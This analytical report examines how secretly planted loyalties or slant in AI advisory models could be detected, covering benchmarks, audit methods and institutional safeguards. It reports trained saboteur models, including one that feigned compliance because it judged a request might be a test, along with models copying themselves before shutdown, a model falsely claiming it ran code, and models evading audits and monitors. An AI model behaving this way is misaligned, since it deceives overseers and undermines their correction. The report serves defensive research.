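Sycophancy, the echoing of leaders' own assumptions that worries Yarhi-Milo, is especially easy to confuse with planted loyalty. If the head of government already prefers the transport minister, a sycophantic assistant and one secretly loyal to that minister would write much the same page. A tester could try to tell them apart by claiming to prefer the health minister and asking for the same summary. Only the sycophantic assistant should switch to favouring the health minister. But a cautious loyal assistant might favour the transport minister only with users who would welcome it, and the tester would then wrongly conclude that it had no planted loyalty.

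Some evidence suggests that sycophancy has less effect than people expect. Abboud and colleagues found that mentioning a user's nationality often changed the answers, but only one of the seven models showed a statistically significant tendency to favour the user's own country. Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people AI advice on 30 kinds of decision. The AI offered more considerations in favour of the option people already preferred, yet on average its advice moved them away from that option, because the information in it generally influenced them more than the flattery did. Most of the experts Schwardmann surveyed had predicted the opposite. Leaders may be less likely to have their own views repeated back to them than Yarhi-Milo fears, though an assistant that works for one leader every day has more chance to learn what that leader wants to hear.

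### Unplanned leanings in foreign policy advice

Models from different developers can give very different advice about war even when nobody is known to have planted a slant. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 400 scenarios, varying the countries involved to produce 66,473 questions. When the only choice was whether to use force, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose force about 17% of the time and a version of Llama 3.1 about 45%, according to *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* from CSIS, the Washington think tank that ran the project with Scale AI. CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* attributes such differences mainly to training data and fine-tuning.

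The models also recommended more escalation for the United States, Britain and France than for China and Russia. It isn't obvious whom this favours. Advice that pushes the United States toward force could strengthen the country, draw it into a war it loses, or just help the hawks in its government win an argument. A tester can measure the direction of advice much more easily than its benefit to a particular actor.

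Developers have since replaced those models. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight later ones, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 151 scenarios. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Both models are Chinese, so a buyer couldn't have predicted the result from the developer's nationality.

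The researchers asked every question five times, shuffling the options. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions, so an official who asks once learns little about a model's leaning. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. The researchers say that differences between countries may be strategically appropriate, and that their design can't show whether they are.

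Results like these can also change from one test to the next. In May 2026, CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* reported that the Chinese model DeepSeek had recommended using nuclear weapons more than 10% of the time, and that DeepSeek and Qwen were significantly more likely than other models to advise states to acquire them. In the August paper, from the same team, Google's Gemini was the model most likely to recommend nuclear use, at 1.9%, and no two models differed significantly in how often they advised acquiring the weapons. An official who read only the earlier account might have suspected Chinese developers of building in a dangerous slant.

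Models can behave as if they had a hidden trigger when nobody is known to have installed one. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three models played rival leaders in simulated nuclear crises. Against the other two models, GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline and won three-quarters of the games with one. It seemed passive when it had unlimited time but escalated sharply when a deadline threatened it with defeat. An investigator who found this pattern in a ministry's model might well suspect a backdoor. But GPT-5.2 played only 12 games against the others, so its record isn't strong evidence of a lasting trait.

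### Changing only who benefits

A *matched comparison* rules out many innocent explanations. The tester gives the model two cases that are identical except for who would benefit, then compares the advice. For the two ministers, the tester could write two versions of a set of imaginary departmental reports, blaming an overspend on the health minister in one and on the transport minister in the other, and ask the model to summarize each.

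Abboud and colleagues used this method for their imaginary conflicts. They kept the date, the place names and all other facts the same, and had another model score each pair of answers for unequal treatment on a scale from 0 to 15. For countries in conflict or tension, such as Russia and Ukraine, the seven models' average scores ranged from 2.9 to 5.0.

Those scores overstate the favouritism, because two long answers always differ somewhat. Even rewording a prompt's opening sentence without swapping the countries produced substantial differences. The researchers also tested fictional countries and pairs with no serious recent conflict, such as France and Germany, as controls. Every model treated the countries in conflict or tension less evenly than these controls, by between 0.5 and 2.1 points. Without controls, an auditor would have mistaken much of the ordinary variation between answers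 for slant.

A more basic weakness of matched comparisons is that real actors differ in ways that can justify different advice. North Korea's conventional forces are weaker than those of its main adversaries, so a competent adviser might consider nuclear threats more seriously when advising North Korea than when advising France. If the transport minister is known for finishing projects, an overspend on a new railway may be less worrying than the same overspend under someone else. The model learned about such differences during training, and a tester can't remove that knowledge by keeping the facts in the question constant.

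If a test uses real names, a developer can always argue that the model's knowledge of those people justified the difference in its advice. Invented names would remove that knowledge, but they would also remove the beneficiary, so a model loyal to the transport minister may not favour "Minister A".

A tester can tell planted slant from ordinary bias more easily by comparing how the model treats the suspected beneficiary and many similar people. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* suggests looking for favouritism that stands out from the random variation in a model's attitudes toward different actors. If the model gave one minister much kinder summaries than 30 others with the same invented record, reputation would be a less convincing explanation, especially if several of the others had better reputations. The tester could also reverse the minister's position on a policy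 such as the fuel tax and see whether the model's advice changed with it.

### How many cases does a test need?

Suppose neutral advice would favour the beneficiary in 50% of close calls, and a slant raises that to 60%. A tester compares one group of cases in which the beneficiary would gain with another in which somebody else would. The tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the slant, and accepts a 5% chance of seeing one where none exists. The number of cases needed in each group is about

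(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385,

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for a 5% significance level and 80% power. The number rises steeply as the slant gets smaller.

| Share of advice that favours the beneficiary | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Rises from 50% to 60% | 385 |
| Rises from 50% to 52% | About 9,800 |
| Rises from 50% to 51% | About 39,000 |

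Even the larger numbers are manageable with test questions, because a model can answer thousands in a day. But the questions have to differ, because asking a model one question 385 times only shows how it answers that question. For this reason, Jensen and colleagues based the statistics in their nuclear study on scenarios rather than individual answers.

Matching the cases in pairs can reduce the number needed. For example, in 15% of pairs a model might recommend "yes" only when the beneficiary gains, in 5% only when the other person gains, and in the rest it might give the same answer to both versions. The shift is still 10 points, but about 155 pairs are enough to detect it.

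Nobody can do this with real decisions. The earlier estimate assumed 50 close calls a year that affect the beneficiary. At that rate, a government would need almost eight years to collect 385 of them and nearly two centuries to collect 9,800, and it would have replaced both the model and the ministers long before then. Real decisions also don't come in matched pairs, since a minister can't promote General Haas and then face the same choice again with a different general.

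Testing is also harder if the model slants its advice only on close calls. If one test question in ten is close enough, a 10-point shift on those questions becomes a one-point shift overall. The tester then needs about 39,000 cases in each group, instead of the 385 that would be enough if the shift applied to every question. The tester could avoid this by writing only closely balanced questions, provided the model also treats them as close.

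Checking for many possible beneficiaries also raises the risk of a false alarm. Banerjee's list of high-priority beneficiaries has about 25 names. If a tester checked an unslanted model for slant toward each one, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 72%, assuming the errors were independent. Lowering the rate to 0.2% for each name would bring the overall risk back to about 5%, but would roughly double the number of cases needed, to about 760 in each group.

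### Did someone plant it?

Once a tester has shown that a slant exists, attribution requires a different kind of evidence. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1% of models have a planted slant, that 90% of those lean toward the air force in budget disputes, and that 30% of clean models do so as well because of their training data. Among 10,000 models, the numbers would be:

| | Lean toward the air force | Don't | Total |
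|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 2,970 | 6,930 | 9,900 |

Someone planted the slant in only 90 of the 3,060 models that have it, so the chance that it was planted in any one of them is about 3%. That is three times the chance before the slant was discovered, but an investigator who accused somebody each time would still be wrong in 97% of cases. Asking the model another million questions could make the investigator certain that the slant exists, but the chance that it was planted would still be about 3%.

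The result depends mostly on how often clean models have the same slant. If only 1% of them did, the chance of a plant would be 48%, and if only one in 1,000 did, it would be 90%. A lean toward the armed forces may be too common to be strong evidence of a plant. A consistent preference for one obscure minister over every rival would be much harder to explain without one. A slant toward a single person is harder to find than a broad one, but it is stronger evidence of a plant. Testers could estimate how common a slant is by running the same comparison on models from many developers, though those models would not be fully independent because their training data is similar.

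A careful attacker could hide planted slant by strengthening a bias that models already have. For example, if an insider at Anthropic increased the mild preference that its models already show for the company, colleagues who noticed could attribute it to ordinary bias.

Evidence about how the slant got into the model can be far more informative. Suppose investigators find an unexplained change to the model's training data, and that such changes turn up in 50% of planted models but only 1% of clean ones, whether or not the clean ones have the slant. The chance of a plant would rise from 3% to about 60%. But this evidence may be hard to obtain. Banerjee and Aarne note that developers train leading models on trillions of fragments of text, which makes it difficult to trace a bias to particular examples. OpenAI failed to explain why GPT-6 Astra did worse work on safety research, which suggests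 that even full access may not be enough.

Even proof that someone planted a slant wouldn't necessarily show who did it. The transport minister benefits from the morning pages, but an ambitious aide might have arranged the slant without the minister's knowledge. A rival could also have planted it, expecting an auditor to find it and blame the minister.

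## What can audits of a model find?

The auditor's access mostly determines what an audit can find. Anyone with an account can question a model. A developer can also let auditors examine the model's internals, search its training data, or train a copy of it further. In experiments so far, questioning has been fairly good at finding a slant that shows in most of a model's answers, but poor at finding one that shows only when a particular person stands to gain. Access to training data has made the clearest difference.

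### Tests of political even-handedness

AI developers' own tests of political bias examine only the model's answers. In November 2025 Anthropic published a test that uses paired prompts, which raise the same topic from opposite sides. In an example from eWeek's *Anthropic*, one prompt asks the model to argue that the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law of 2010, strengthens healthcare, and the other asks for the opposing case. Anthropic wants both answers to show "equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis", according to Fortune (2025). An AI model grades each pair. The score reflects how well the tested model engages with opposing perspectives and how often it refuses to answer, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025).

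OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* tests models with prompts meant to represent how people use ChatGPT. It scores the answers for several kinds of bias that the company had observed in its models.

Fortune reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched or beat its competitors on Anthropic's test, and OpenAI said that GPT-5 showed less political bias than any of its earlier models. Both companies have since released newer models. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), published before the US midterm elections, sets the aim of giving comprehensive, accurate and balanced answers.

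The scores depend partly on the grader. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check in which OpenAI's GPT-5 graded a sample of 250 prompts that Claude had also graded. The two graders disagreed most about Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed even though one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. With a grader like that, an assistant could pass by responding politely to a request for the case against General Haas without making it. Anthropic acknowledged that there is no agreed definition of political bias or agreed way to measure it.

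These tests measure whether a model treats opposing opinions alike, so they could miss a secret loyalty even if the grading were perfect. A model loyal to the transport minister, for example, could write equally good essays on opposing sides of a health insurance debate. Finding that loyalty would take a matched comparison.

OpenAI's test also leaves out answers that use web search, because separate systems find and select the sources. This is a reasonable way to keep a test manageable, but the same exclusion would have left out Grok's searches for Elon Musk's opinions. It also leaves out much of what an assistant does when an official asks for evidence on a subject.

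### Finding a hidden goal

Researchers have also tested whether auditors can find a goal that was deliberately trained into a model. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) calls this an auditing game. One team trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, which was to exploit known flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The team also trained the model not to reveal this goal. Other teams then tried to work out what it was.

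Three of the four auditing teams found the goal. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that their success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without those samples failed. A single failure could have other causes, such as a less skilled team.

Later work with AI auditors supports the same conclusion, however. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI agent played the same game many times. Alone, it won 13% of the time, and it often lost because it fixated on an early guess. The win rate rose to 42% when the researchers pooled the findings of many agents. Searching the training data and examining the audited model's internals were both key to winning. In one case, the agent suspected from the internals that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by questioning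 the model.

Lamerton and Roger found that questioning revealed a planted loyalty only when the auditors knew the beneficiary, and seldom even then, while checks of the training data did flag planted examples. But those models urged extreme acts, so the experiment did not test subtle advice. Checks of training data might work much less well against advisory slant. A training example that encourages political violence stands out among ordinary conversations, but a reviewer could read thousands of summaries that mention the new railway line before the overspend without becoming suspicious. The experiment by Draganov and colleagues described earlier, in which models grew fond of the United Kingdom from data that never openly mentioned it, gives another reason to doubt such checks.

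A ministry that gets its assistant through a contractor may not be able to see the training data anyway.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

One game with one hidden goal can't show which methods work in general, so *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses 56 models. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations, and was trained not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model, sometimes with an extra tool, then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. It succeeded if any guess was right.

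| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, and a helper that has the model continue many pieces of plain text | 58.0% |
| Conversation, and a helper that has the model write many users' messages | 53.2% |
| Conversation, and a helper that writes the openings of many of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Conversation, and reports from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
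| Conversation, and a tool that pushes the model's internals toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools get the model to produce text it would not normally produce as an assistant, where its training to conceal planted behaviour may have less effect. One such behaviour was to give Anthropic's researchers only praise while treating everyone else normally. The investigator rarely discovered this through conversation. When a tool had the model write users' messages, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies, and identified the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on how it was planted. A model that favours the transport minister might be detected similarly, if it invented officials with questions about railways.

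Tools that examine a model's internals raised the average success rate from 40% to 47% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost four points on models with the stronger training against confession. The hardest group to audit had this stronger training and had also learned its behaviour from examples rather than from documents describing it. In that group, the average success rate across all tools was 22%, and no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two points. An attacker would presumably choose the training methods that produced this group.

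The honesty tool did worst, partly because it often made models confess to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time looking into them. If a ministry's assistant confessed to favouring the transport minister, the ministry would need to confirm this from the assistant's advice before accusing anyone.

These rates may underestimate what auditors can do now, because the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. They may also overstate how well auditors would find behaviours that develop more diffusely, since Sheshadri and colleagues think behaviours planted by narrow training could be easier to find. The rates don't measure how often the investigator would wrongly flag a model with no planted behaviour, because every model in the collection had one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested auditors on a mix of models that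 were hiding their abilities and decoys that were not, and the auditors misjudged most of the models.

### The closest tests of planted slant

No published study appears to have planted a gradual slant in a model's advice and then asked auditors to find it. Two behaviours in *AuditBench* come fairly close. One is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and the other is self-promotion, which includes summarising information in ways that flatter the model.

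The self-promotion appeared in ordinary answers, so the investigator reliably discovered it through conversation. The preference for Russia was harder to find, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that ordinary questions often failed to bring it out. Both behaviours are slants with a beneficiary that the model doesn't disclose, and they differ mainly in how often an auditor who doesn't know what to look for will happen to see them.

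It is also uncertain how slanted these models are. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tested smaller versions of 13 of the models before using them in an experiment. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its answers to questions designed to trigger it, and at least 20 percentage points more often than the unmodified model, after allowing for chance. Six failed, including the one that favours Russia and the one that promotes itself.

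Excluding weak examples was sensible, because testing a detection method on a model with little to detect can't show whether the method works. But the same check would exclude from the research a slant that raised the share of advice favouring a beneficiary from 50% to 60%. By the earlier estimate, a slant of that size could change several government decisions a year.

The grading could also miss a slant. Kane and colleagues told the AI grader to judge the direction of an answer's conclusion, and to give zero to a balanced answer that ended up neutral or aligned with the West. A briefing that opened with Moscow's security concerns, gave them twice as much space and then recommended nothing would probably have been graded as unslanted. The morning page about the two ministers has no conclusion, so it could not be graded this way.

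### Retraining a copy of the model

Kane and colleagues tested a method that requires permission to train the model further. The auditor copies the model and trains the copy on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, but lets only a small part of the copy change, usually 3% to 25% of the numbers that training would otherwise adjust. A model that already has the behaviour hidden in it tends to show it openly after less training than a model that doesn't.

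They first tried this on five models that misbehaved only when told that nobody would review their answers. One left out obvious risks. Ten kinds of trick question failed to distinguish these models from models without hidden misbehaviour, but the retraining method distinguished all five. It also worked on all seven *AuditBench* models that had passed the check, including the one that praised Anthropic's researchers. For those seven, the training examples were related to the hidden behaviour but didn't match it exactly, so the auditor's guess doesn't have to be exact.

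This method is promising for finding slant because the auditor doesn't have to know what triggers it. A ministry could train one copy of its assistant to favour the transport minister openly, train 30 more to favour other politicians, and see whether the first copy learned unusually fast. Nobody seems to have tried this with loyalties. The experiment excluded the model that favours Russia because that model had failed the check. Kane and colleagues also haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

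The method can't distinguish planted slant from ordinary bias. It also found that one of Alibaba's Qwen models tended to claim it had run code when it hadn't, a behavior nobody is known to have planted.

### Testing a list of names

Banerjee is more optimistic about finding loyalties, because every loyalty has a beneficiary and there are few plausible beneficiaries. Auditors could test for loyalty to each of about 25 high-priority names by putting the model in realistic situations where they would expect a loyal model to act. This wouldn't work for a model that had developed strange goals of its own, since nobody could list all the possible goals.

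Knowing what to look for helps. Anthropic built another agent that designs a test for a behaviour someone has described to it. In 88% of its attempts, the test separated models that had the behaviour from models that didn't. The failures were mostly on a few subtle or rare behaviours, and careful slant is also likely to be subtle or rare.

Lamerton and Roger point out that a list of names isn't enough, because a loyalty may appear only in certain circumstances. The auditor has to test every name in every circumstance. With 25 names, 40 circumstances and 20 conversations for each combination, that would take 20,000 conversations. With 2,000 names, it would take 1.6 million. Lamerton and Roger call even a moderately broad search computationally prohibitive.

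That argument seems too pessimistic for the short list. A large developer could afford 20,000 conversations, and probably also the hundreds of questions per combination needed to detect a ten-point slant. The argument is more convincing for the long list, especially if each conversation must be elaborate enough to seem real.

The short list is also wrong for many governments, since it probably omits people like General Haas. A ministry could write a better list for its own assistant that includes its ministers, senior officers and largest contractors. The ministry also knows which promotions, budgets and contracts are coming up, so it can guess the circumstances better than an outsider. Its list would still miss a beneficiary nobody had thought of, such as a deputy who gains whenever two better-known rivals damage each other.

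### When a model recognises the test

Testing a model by swapping one minister's name for another works only if the model behaves in the test as it does in real use. The swap alone doesn't show the model that it is being tested, because it normally sees one version at a time. But an assistant that can search the ministry's files might notice that the overspend described in the question never happened, and so recognize the test.

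Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran a blind trial of Anthropic's usual audit, reported in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. A human auditor working with an AI agent classified all five correctly within two hours. One saboteur refused an employee's improper request to release another model. It wrote in its reasoning that the request might be a test, and that refusing could earn it trust and more freedom for sabotage later. The disguised enemy in Sobel's theory uses much the same strategy.

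The auditor could read that reasoning, and the researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide anything. If the model had not written its reasoning down, the transcript would have shown only an assistant correctly following security rules. Treutlein and colleagues did not try subtle saboteurs or ones trained to recognise tests, and they list both as future work.

Their auditor's method also would not work well against slant. The AI agent caught only one saboteur using average scores and a summary for each model. The human caught the other two by reading the most suspicious transcripts, a few of which were damning. Slant shows up in the average, so an auditor who reads the 50 worst pages may find nothing to object to.

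Developers have begun to measure how often models recognise tests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model says it is being evaluated during safety tests with how often it says so in a test based on ordinary users' conversations. If the rate is much higher in the safety tests, their results are less trustworthy, as with Apollo Research's tests of GPT-6 Astra. But this measure misses cases where a model recognises a test and doesn't say so. Anthropic has measured how distinguishable its audit conversations are from real use, and has given its automated auditor material from real deployments to make the conversations more realistic. A ministry's own past requests would provide plenty of such material, if it is willing to let an auditor see them.

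A model can also pass a test because it doesn't notice an opportunity to misbehave. One scenario in the *Beam Model Technical Report* tested whether a model would copy itself elsewhere before a shutdown. Several models scored zero for this misbehaviour without considering it, because they hadn't realised that the shutdown would interrupt their work. Similarly, an assistant secretly loyal to the transport minister might give fair advice on a fuel tax because it didn't see how the tax would help the minister. It would pass the audit, but might start slanting its advice after an update that made it better at politics.

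## How can institutions guard against slanted advice?

A model may pass an audit and then slant a briefing six months later, so officials also need safeguards in how they request, check and act on advice. Intelligence agencies have long tried to stop analysts from slanting their reports, and most of their rules also make sense for advice from a model.

### Standards for intelligence reports

In 2004, after the 9/11 attacks and the mistaken intelligence on Iraq, Congress created the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) and told it to grade the quality of US intelligence reports. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (Intelligence Community Directive 203, 2015) forbids analysts from shaping an assessment to suit a particular audience, agenda or policy viewpoint. Analysts must also describe how reliable their sources are, separate evidence from assumptions, assess plausible alternatives,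 acknowledge significant contrary information and explain any change from earlier reports. The directive also defines words for probability, so "likely" means a 55–80% chance and "very likely" means 80–95%.

If a defence ministry adopted these rules, the slanted page on General Haas would break several of them. It hid the survey's low response rate, left out the former aide's link to the contracts, and warned of double the risk without giving the figures. A reviewer could send the page back for any of these reasons without accusing anyone of disloyalty, which is useful when nobody can tell planted slant from ordinary bias.

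The rules offer less protection against slant in order and emphasis. They call for a clear main message up front, so a slanted model could justify opening with whatever helps the faction it favors. It could also satisfy the rule on alternatives by describing weak ones.

ODNI scores a sample of each agency's reports on a four-point scale for each of nine standards. Bishop (2024), in *Benchmarking Best Practices*, says that official evaluators have seen steady improvement, and that even many critics think the standards have improved the weakest reports, if not the best ones. But a report can follow the standards more closely without being fairer, and reviewers may not grade consistently. *Better together* examined the untested assumption that the standards allow reliable grading and concluded, in the words of its full title, that reliable use "requires collective analysis", so one busy reviewer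 per page probably wouldn't be enough.

### Comparing hypotheses

Many agencies also teach Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. The analyst lists the explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then rates how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation, from −2 to 2. Only the negative ratings count, and the explanation with the smallest total against it ranks first. This should discourage analysts from collecting support for a favourite. It might also expose advice based on a stricter standard of proof for one side, because the analyst rates every explanation against the same evidence.

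But ignoring the positive ratings wastes information. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, give the example of an explanation rated 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, which ranks below one rated 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. They randomly assigned 50 British analysts to use the technique or to work however they liked. The analysts estimated the chances that a detainee belonged to each of four fictional tribes, using 12 clues with known statistics. Those who worked as they liked were slightly more accurate.

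Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, found mixed evidence that the technique reduced confirmation bias, and some sign that it increased inconsistency and error. The analysts trained in the technique also skipped some of its steps. Like the other study, this one had 50 analysts, and the two studies share two authors, so they may not be independent evidence.

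Statistical methods helped much more. When Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaged them across analysts, the average error fell by 61%. But averaging would do little to remove a slant that all the analysts had picked up from the same assistant, and a table of hypotheses can't make up for evidence the assistant never supplied.

### Devil's advocates and real dissenters

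People who really disagree with a briefing seem to be more useful to a minister than someone appointed to argue against it. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) describes an experiment with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Groups tended to look for information that supported the option they already preferred. Including a member who favoured another option prevented this better than having a devil's advocate did. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) compared a sincere minority with three versions of the devil's advocate, and the minority did better than all of them.

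Neither experiment involved AI, but the results suggest that asking an assistant to argue the other side is a weak safeguard. The objections would be role-play, and a slanted model can produce ones that are easy to answer.

Officials can also ignore a devil's advocate, and may find it easy to discount objections from someone whose job is to raise them. Israeli military intelligence has a unit meant to challenge prevailing assessments, and Israeli media reported that the unit's head issued four warnings in the three weeks before the Hamas attack of October 2023.

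Some governments give sincere dissenters an official way to object. The US State Department set up its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War, so that diplomats could challenge policy without going through their superiors. *Stifling Dissent*, a review of such channels at six agencies by the watchdog group POGO, found that employees seldom used them, often feared retaliation and could point to few public successes. Some former senior officials said the channels were little used because people felt free to disagree informally.

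The Foreign Service Journal (2011) published the judgement that the State Department's dissent channel had done little to affect foreign policy in 40 years. The Foreign Service Journal (2023) argued that strong dissents had influenced how leaders thought about the same problems years later. Such delayed influence would do little for a deputy who had already lost a command because of slanted advice.

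POGO considers channels that oblige the agency to settle the dispute much more likely to produce identifiable changes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission created one in 1980, after the Three Mile Island accident. These channels mostly handle technical questions. A complaint that the assistant always opens with the health minister's failures is technical enough for a ministry to test with a matched comparison, and the health minister's staff have a strong incentive to make it. POGO also notes that some channels accept complaints from contractors' employees, who may be the only people to have seen the assistant's standing instructions.

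### A second briefing from another supplier

Banerjee argues that models from different AI companies would not share the same secret loyalty, because one attacker is unlikely to compromise every company. A government could therefore have Claude, Gemini and GPT work on the same problem and check one another's answers. If one model had a secret loyalty, comparing its answers with those of the other two should reveal the discrepancy.

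The basic argument for consulting a second model is good. If each of two models has a 1% chance of being loyal to General Haas, and the chances are independent, both are loyal in only one case in 10,000. But if there is a 10% chance that a loyalty in one has also reached the other, the figure rises to one in 1,000.

A loyalty could spread between models because developers collect much of the same public text, or because they train models on text that other models wrote. *Secretly Loyal AIs* describes research on "subliminal learning", in which a model picks up another's traits, such as a favourite animal, from training data with no apparent connection to them. A strategic loyalty may be too complicated to spread this way. A simple preference for one politician seems more likely to spread, and might be enough to slant a summary.

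Ordinary biases that several models share are a more immediate problem. All four models in the UN study described earlier overestimated how supportive the United States, Britain and France had been, so any two of them could have agreed and both been wrong. A government can also undo the independence of different companies' models by offering them through one portal. Whoever writes the portal's instructions, or runs the search that supplies its documents, could slant every model's answers.

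Banerjee's biggest reservation is that one company will probably pull far ahead of the rest. An official who gets conflicting advice from a strong model and a much weaker one has good reason to believe the stronger one. The weaker model might still detect that a summary had left out an inquiry, since that takes less skill than planning a war.

A disagreement between two models is only weak evidence of a planted slant, because unslanted models often disagree too. Two of the models in the CSIS tests chose force at such different rates that they must have disagreed on at least 28% of the questions. Suppose two unslanted models each favour General Haas in half of close calls and give different advice in 30% of them. If somebody then slants one model to favour him in 60% of close calls, the pattern of disagreement changes only slightly.

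| Which models favour the general | Neither slanted | A slanted |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 35% | 38% |
| Only A | 15% | 22% |
| Only B | 15% | 12% |
| Neither | 35% | 28% |

In this example, the slant is equally likely to reverse any answer that A would otherwise have given against the general. If an official starts with a 1% suspicion that A is slanted, one case in which only A favours the general should raise it to about 1.5%. Many disagreements are stronger evidence. A slanted A would take the general's side in about 65% of them, but the official would need about 90 disagreements, or 260 close calls, to have a good chance of noticing. Even then, the official would know only that the two models lean differently. B might be the slanted one, or both might have acquired their leanings by accident.

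The contents of the second briefing are more useful than the fact that it disagrees. If it includes the fact that the inspector will report on the general's contracts in May, the minister can check the date and reconsider a short extension without having to work out which model favors which faction. This works best if each model searches the files separately, because two models given the same documents would both miss whatever those documents leave out.

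### Records of what the model was asked and what it read

Much slant becomes visible only across many pages of advice, so institutions have to keep records of it. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* proposes comprehensive logs of the US government's use of AI, which would legally count as federal records. The government would have to keep the logs itself, because its contracts often forbid AI companies to retain any data.

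A useful log would include the question, the standing instructions, the exact version of the model, the documents the model opened and its answer. The list of documents would show whether the assistant had read the inspector's file. If the supplier kept the old version of the model, an auditor could rerun last year's request with a different general's name.

Forethought also wants software to flag suspicious AI behaviour automatically to a court or a congressional committee. It argues that AI systems are easier to audit than people because they write out their reasoning and leave records. Automatic flagging seems most promising for conspicuous acts, such as an unlawful surveillance order. A slanted summary contains no such act, and if slanted pages are rare, nearly all flagged pages will be false alarms. Recent models can also sometimes evade monitors that read their reasoning.

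Keeping logs of officials' questions also carries risks. Any government that obtained a stolen log would learn what American agencies didn't know, as Cuba could from Ana Montes, its spy in the Defense Intelligence Agency. Officials who expect Congress to read their questions may ask fewer frank ones, or use a private account that leaves no official record.

### Who can change the model

Good control over changes could prevent a planted slant from entering a model. *Secretly Loyal AIs* recommends that several independent teams approve any new main model, and that the company keep a permanent record of approvals and check stored models for tampering. Safety staff should be able to read the model's standing instructions and the history of changes to them. A rule like this might well have stopped the instruction for Grok to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump.

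Banerjee adds that an attacker will probably direct an AI research system to do the technical work. The attacker has to give those instructions in fairly plain language, so a company could monitor what its employees ask such systems to do. This should be easier than detecting deception by a very capable model.

The people with the most power over a model also have the most power over its safeguards. A chief executive, for example, may be able to approve an exception or switch off the monitoring. Reviewers could also approve harmful training data in good faith, because subliminal learning can pass on a slant through data that shows no visible sign of it. Banerjee and Aarne consider access controls, tamper-proof logs and programmes against insider threats underdeveloped, and doubt that market incentives alone will lead companies to fund them. They propose that US intelligence agencies test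 AI companies' security and that private firms test leading models by trying to poison them. None of these measures would affect ordinary bias, which can arise without anyone tampering with the model.

Developers also publish rules for how their models should behave, often called specifications or constitutions. xAI's instruction that Grok should not base its answers on Musk's stated beliefs is a narrow example of a rule against hidden allegiance. Outsiders can test whether a model follows such a rule, and a company that has published one will find it harder to defend a slant as intended. But someone planting a loyalty is unlikely to publish an exception for it. If a developer uses the written rules to train the model, someone could plant a loyalty by secretly altering them, so the published version needs to match the one used in training.

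### Neutrality as a condition of sale

The US government requires the language models it buys to be truthful and ideologically neutral. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office (OMB), implements an executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025. Developers may not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

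The rule on developers covers slant that is both deliberate and concealed, while the broader requirements cover ordinary bias. The rule may not cover personal favouritism, because a preference for General Haas over an equally conservative rival is neither partisan nor ideological. Such a preference could still breach the memo's demand for objectivity.

Vendors must provide basic documents about a model and a way for users to report biased answers. An agency may also ask for the standing instructions, the results of bias tests, and any changes made by a reseller, which could expose a slant that a contractor added. The memo discourages agencies from demanding the model's weights. It exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the rules to them where practicable. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

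Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects that vendors largely assess themselves and that agencies need to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". Hickok's organisation and others had complained that Grok was neither objective nor neutral, citing examples that included its claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, but the administration kept expanding its use. Hickok is a party to the dispute, and officials may simply have disagreed with the complaint. Since the government doesn't publish its tests, outsiders can't tell whether it applied the rule fairly.

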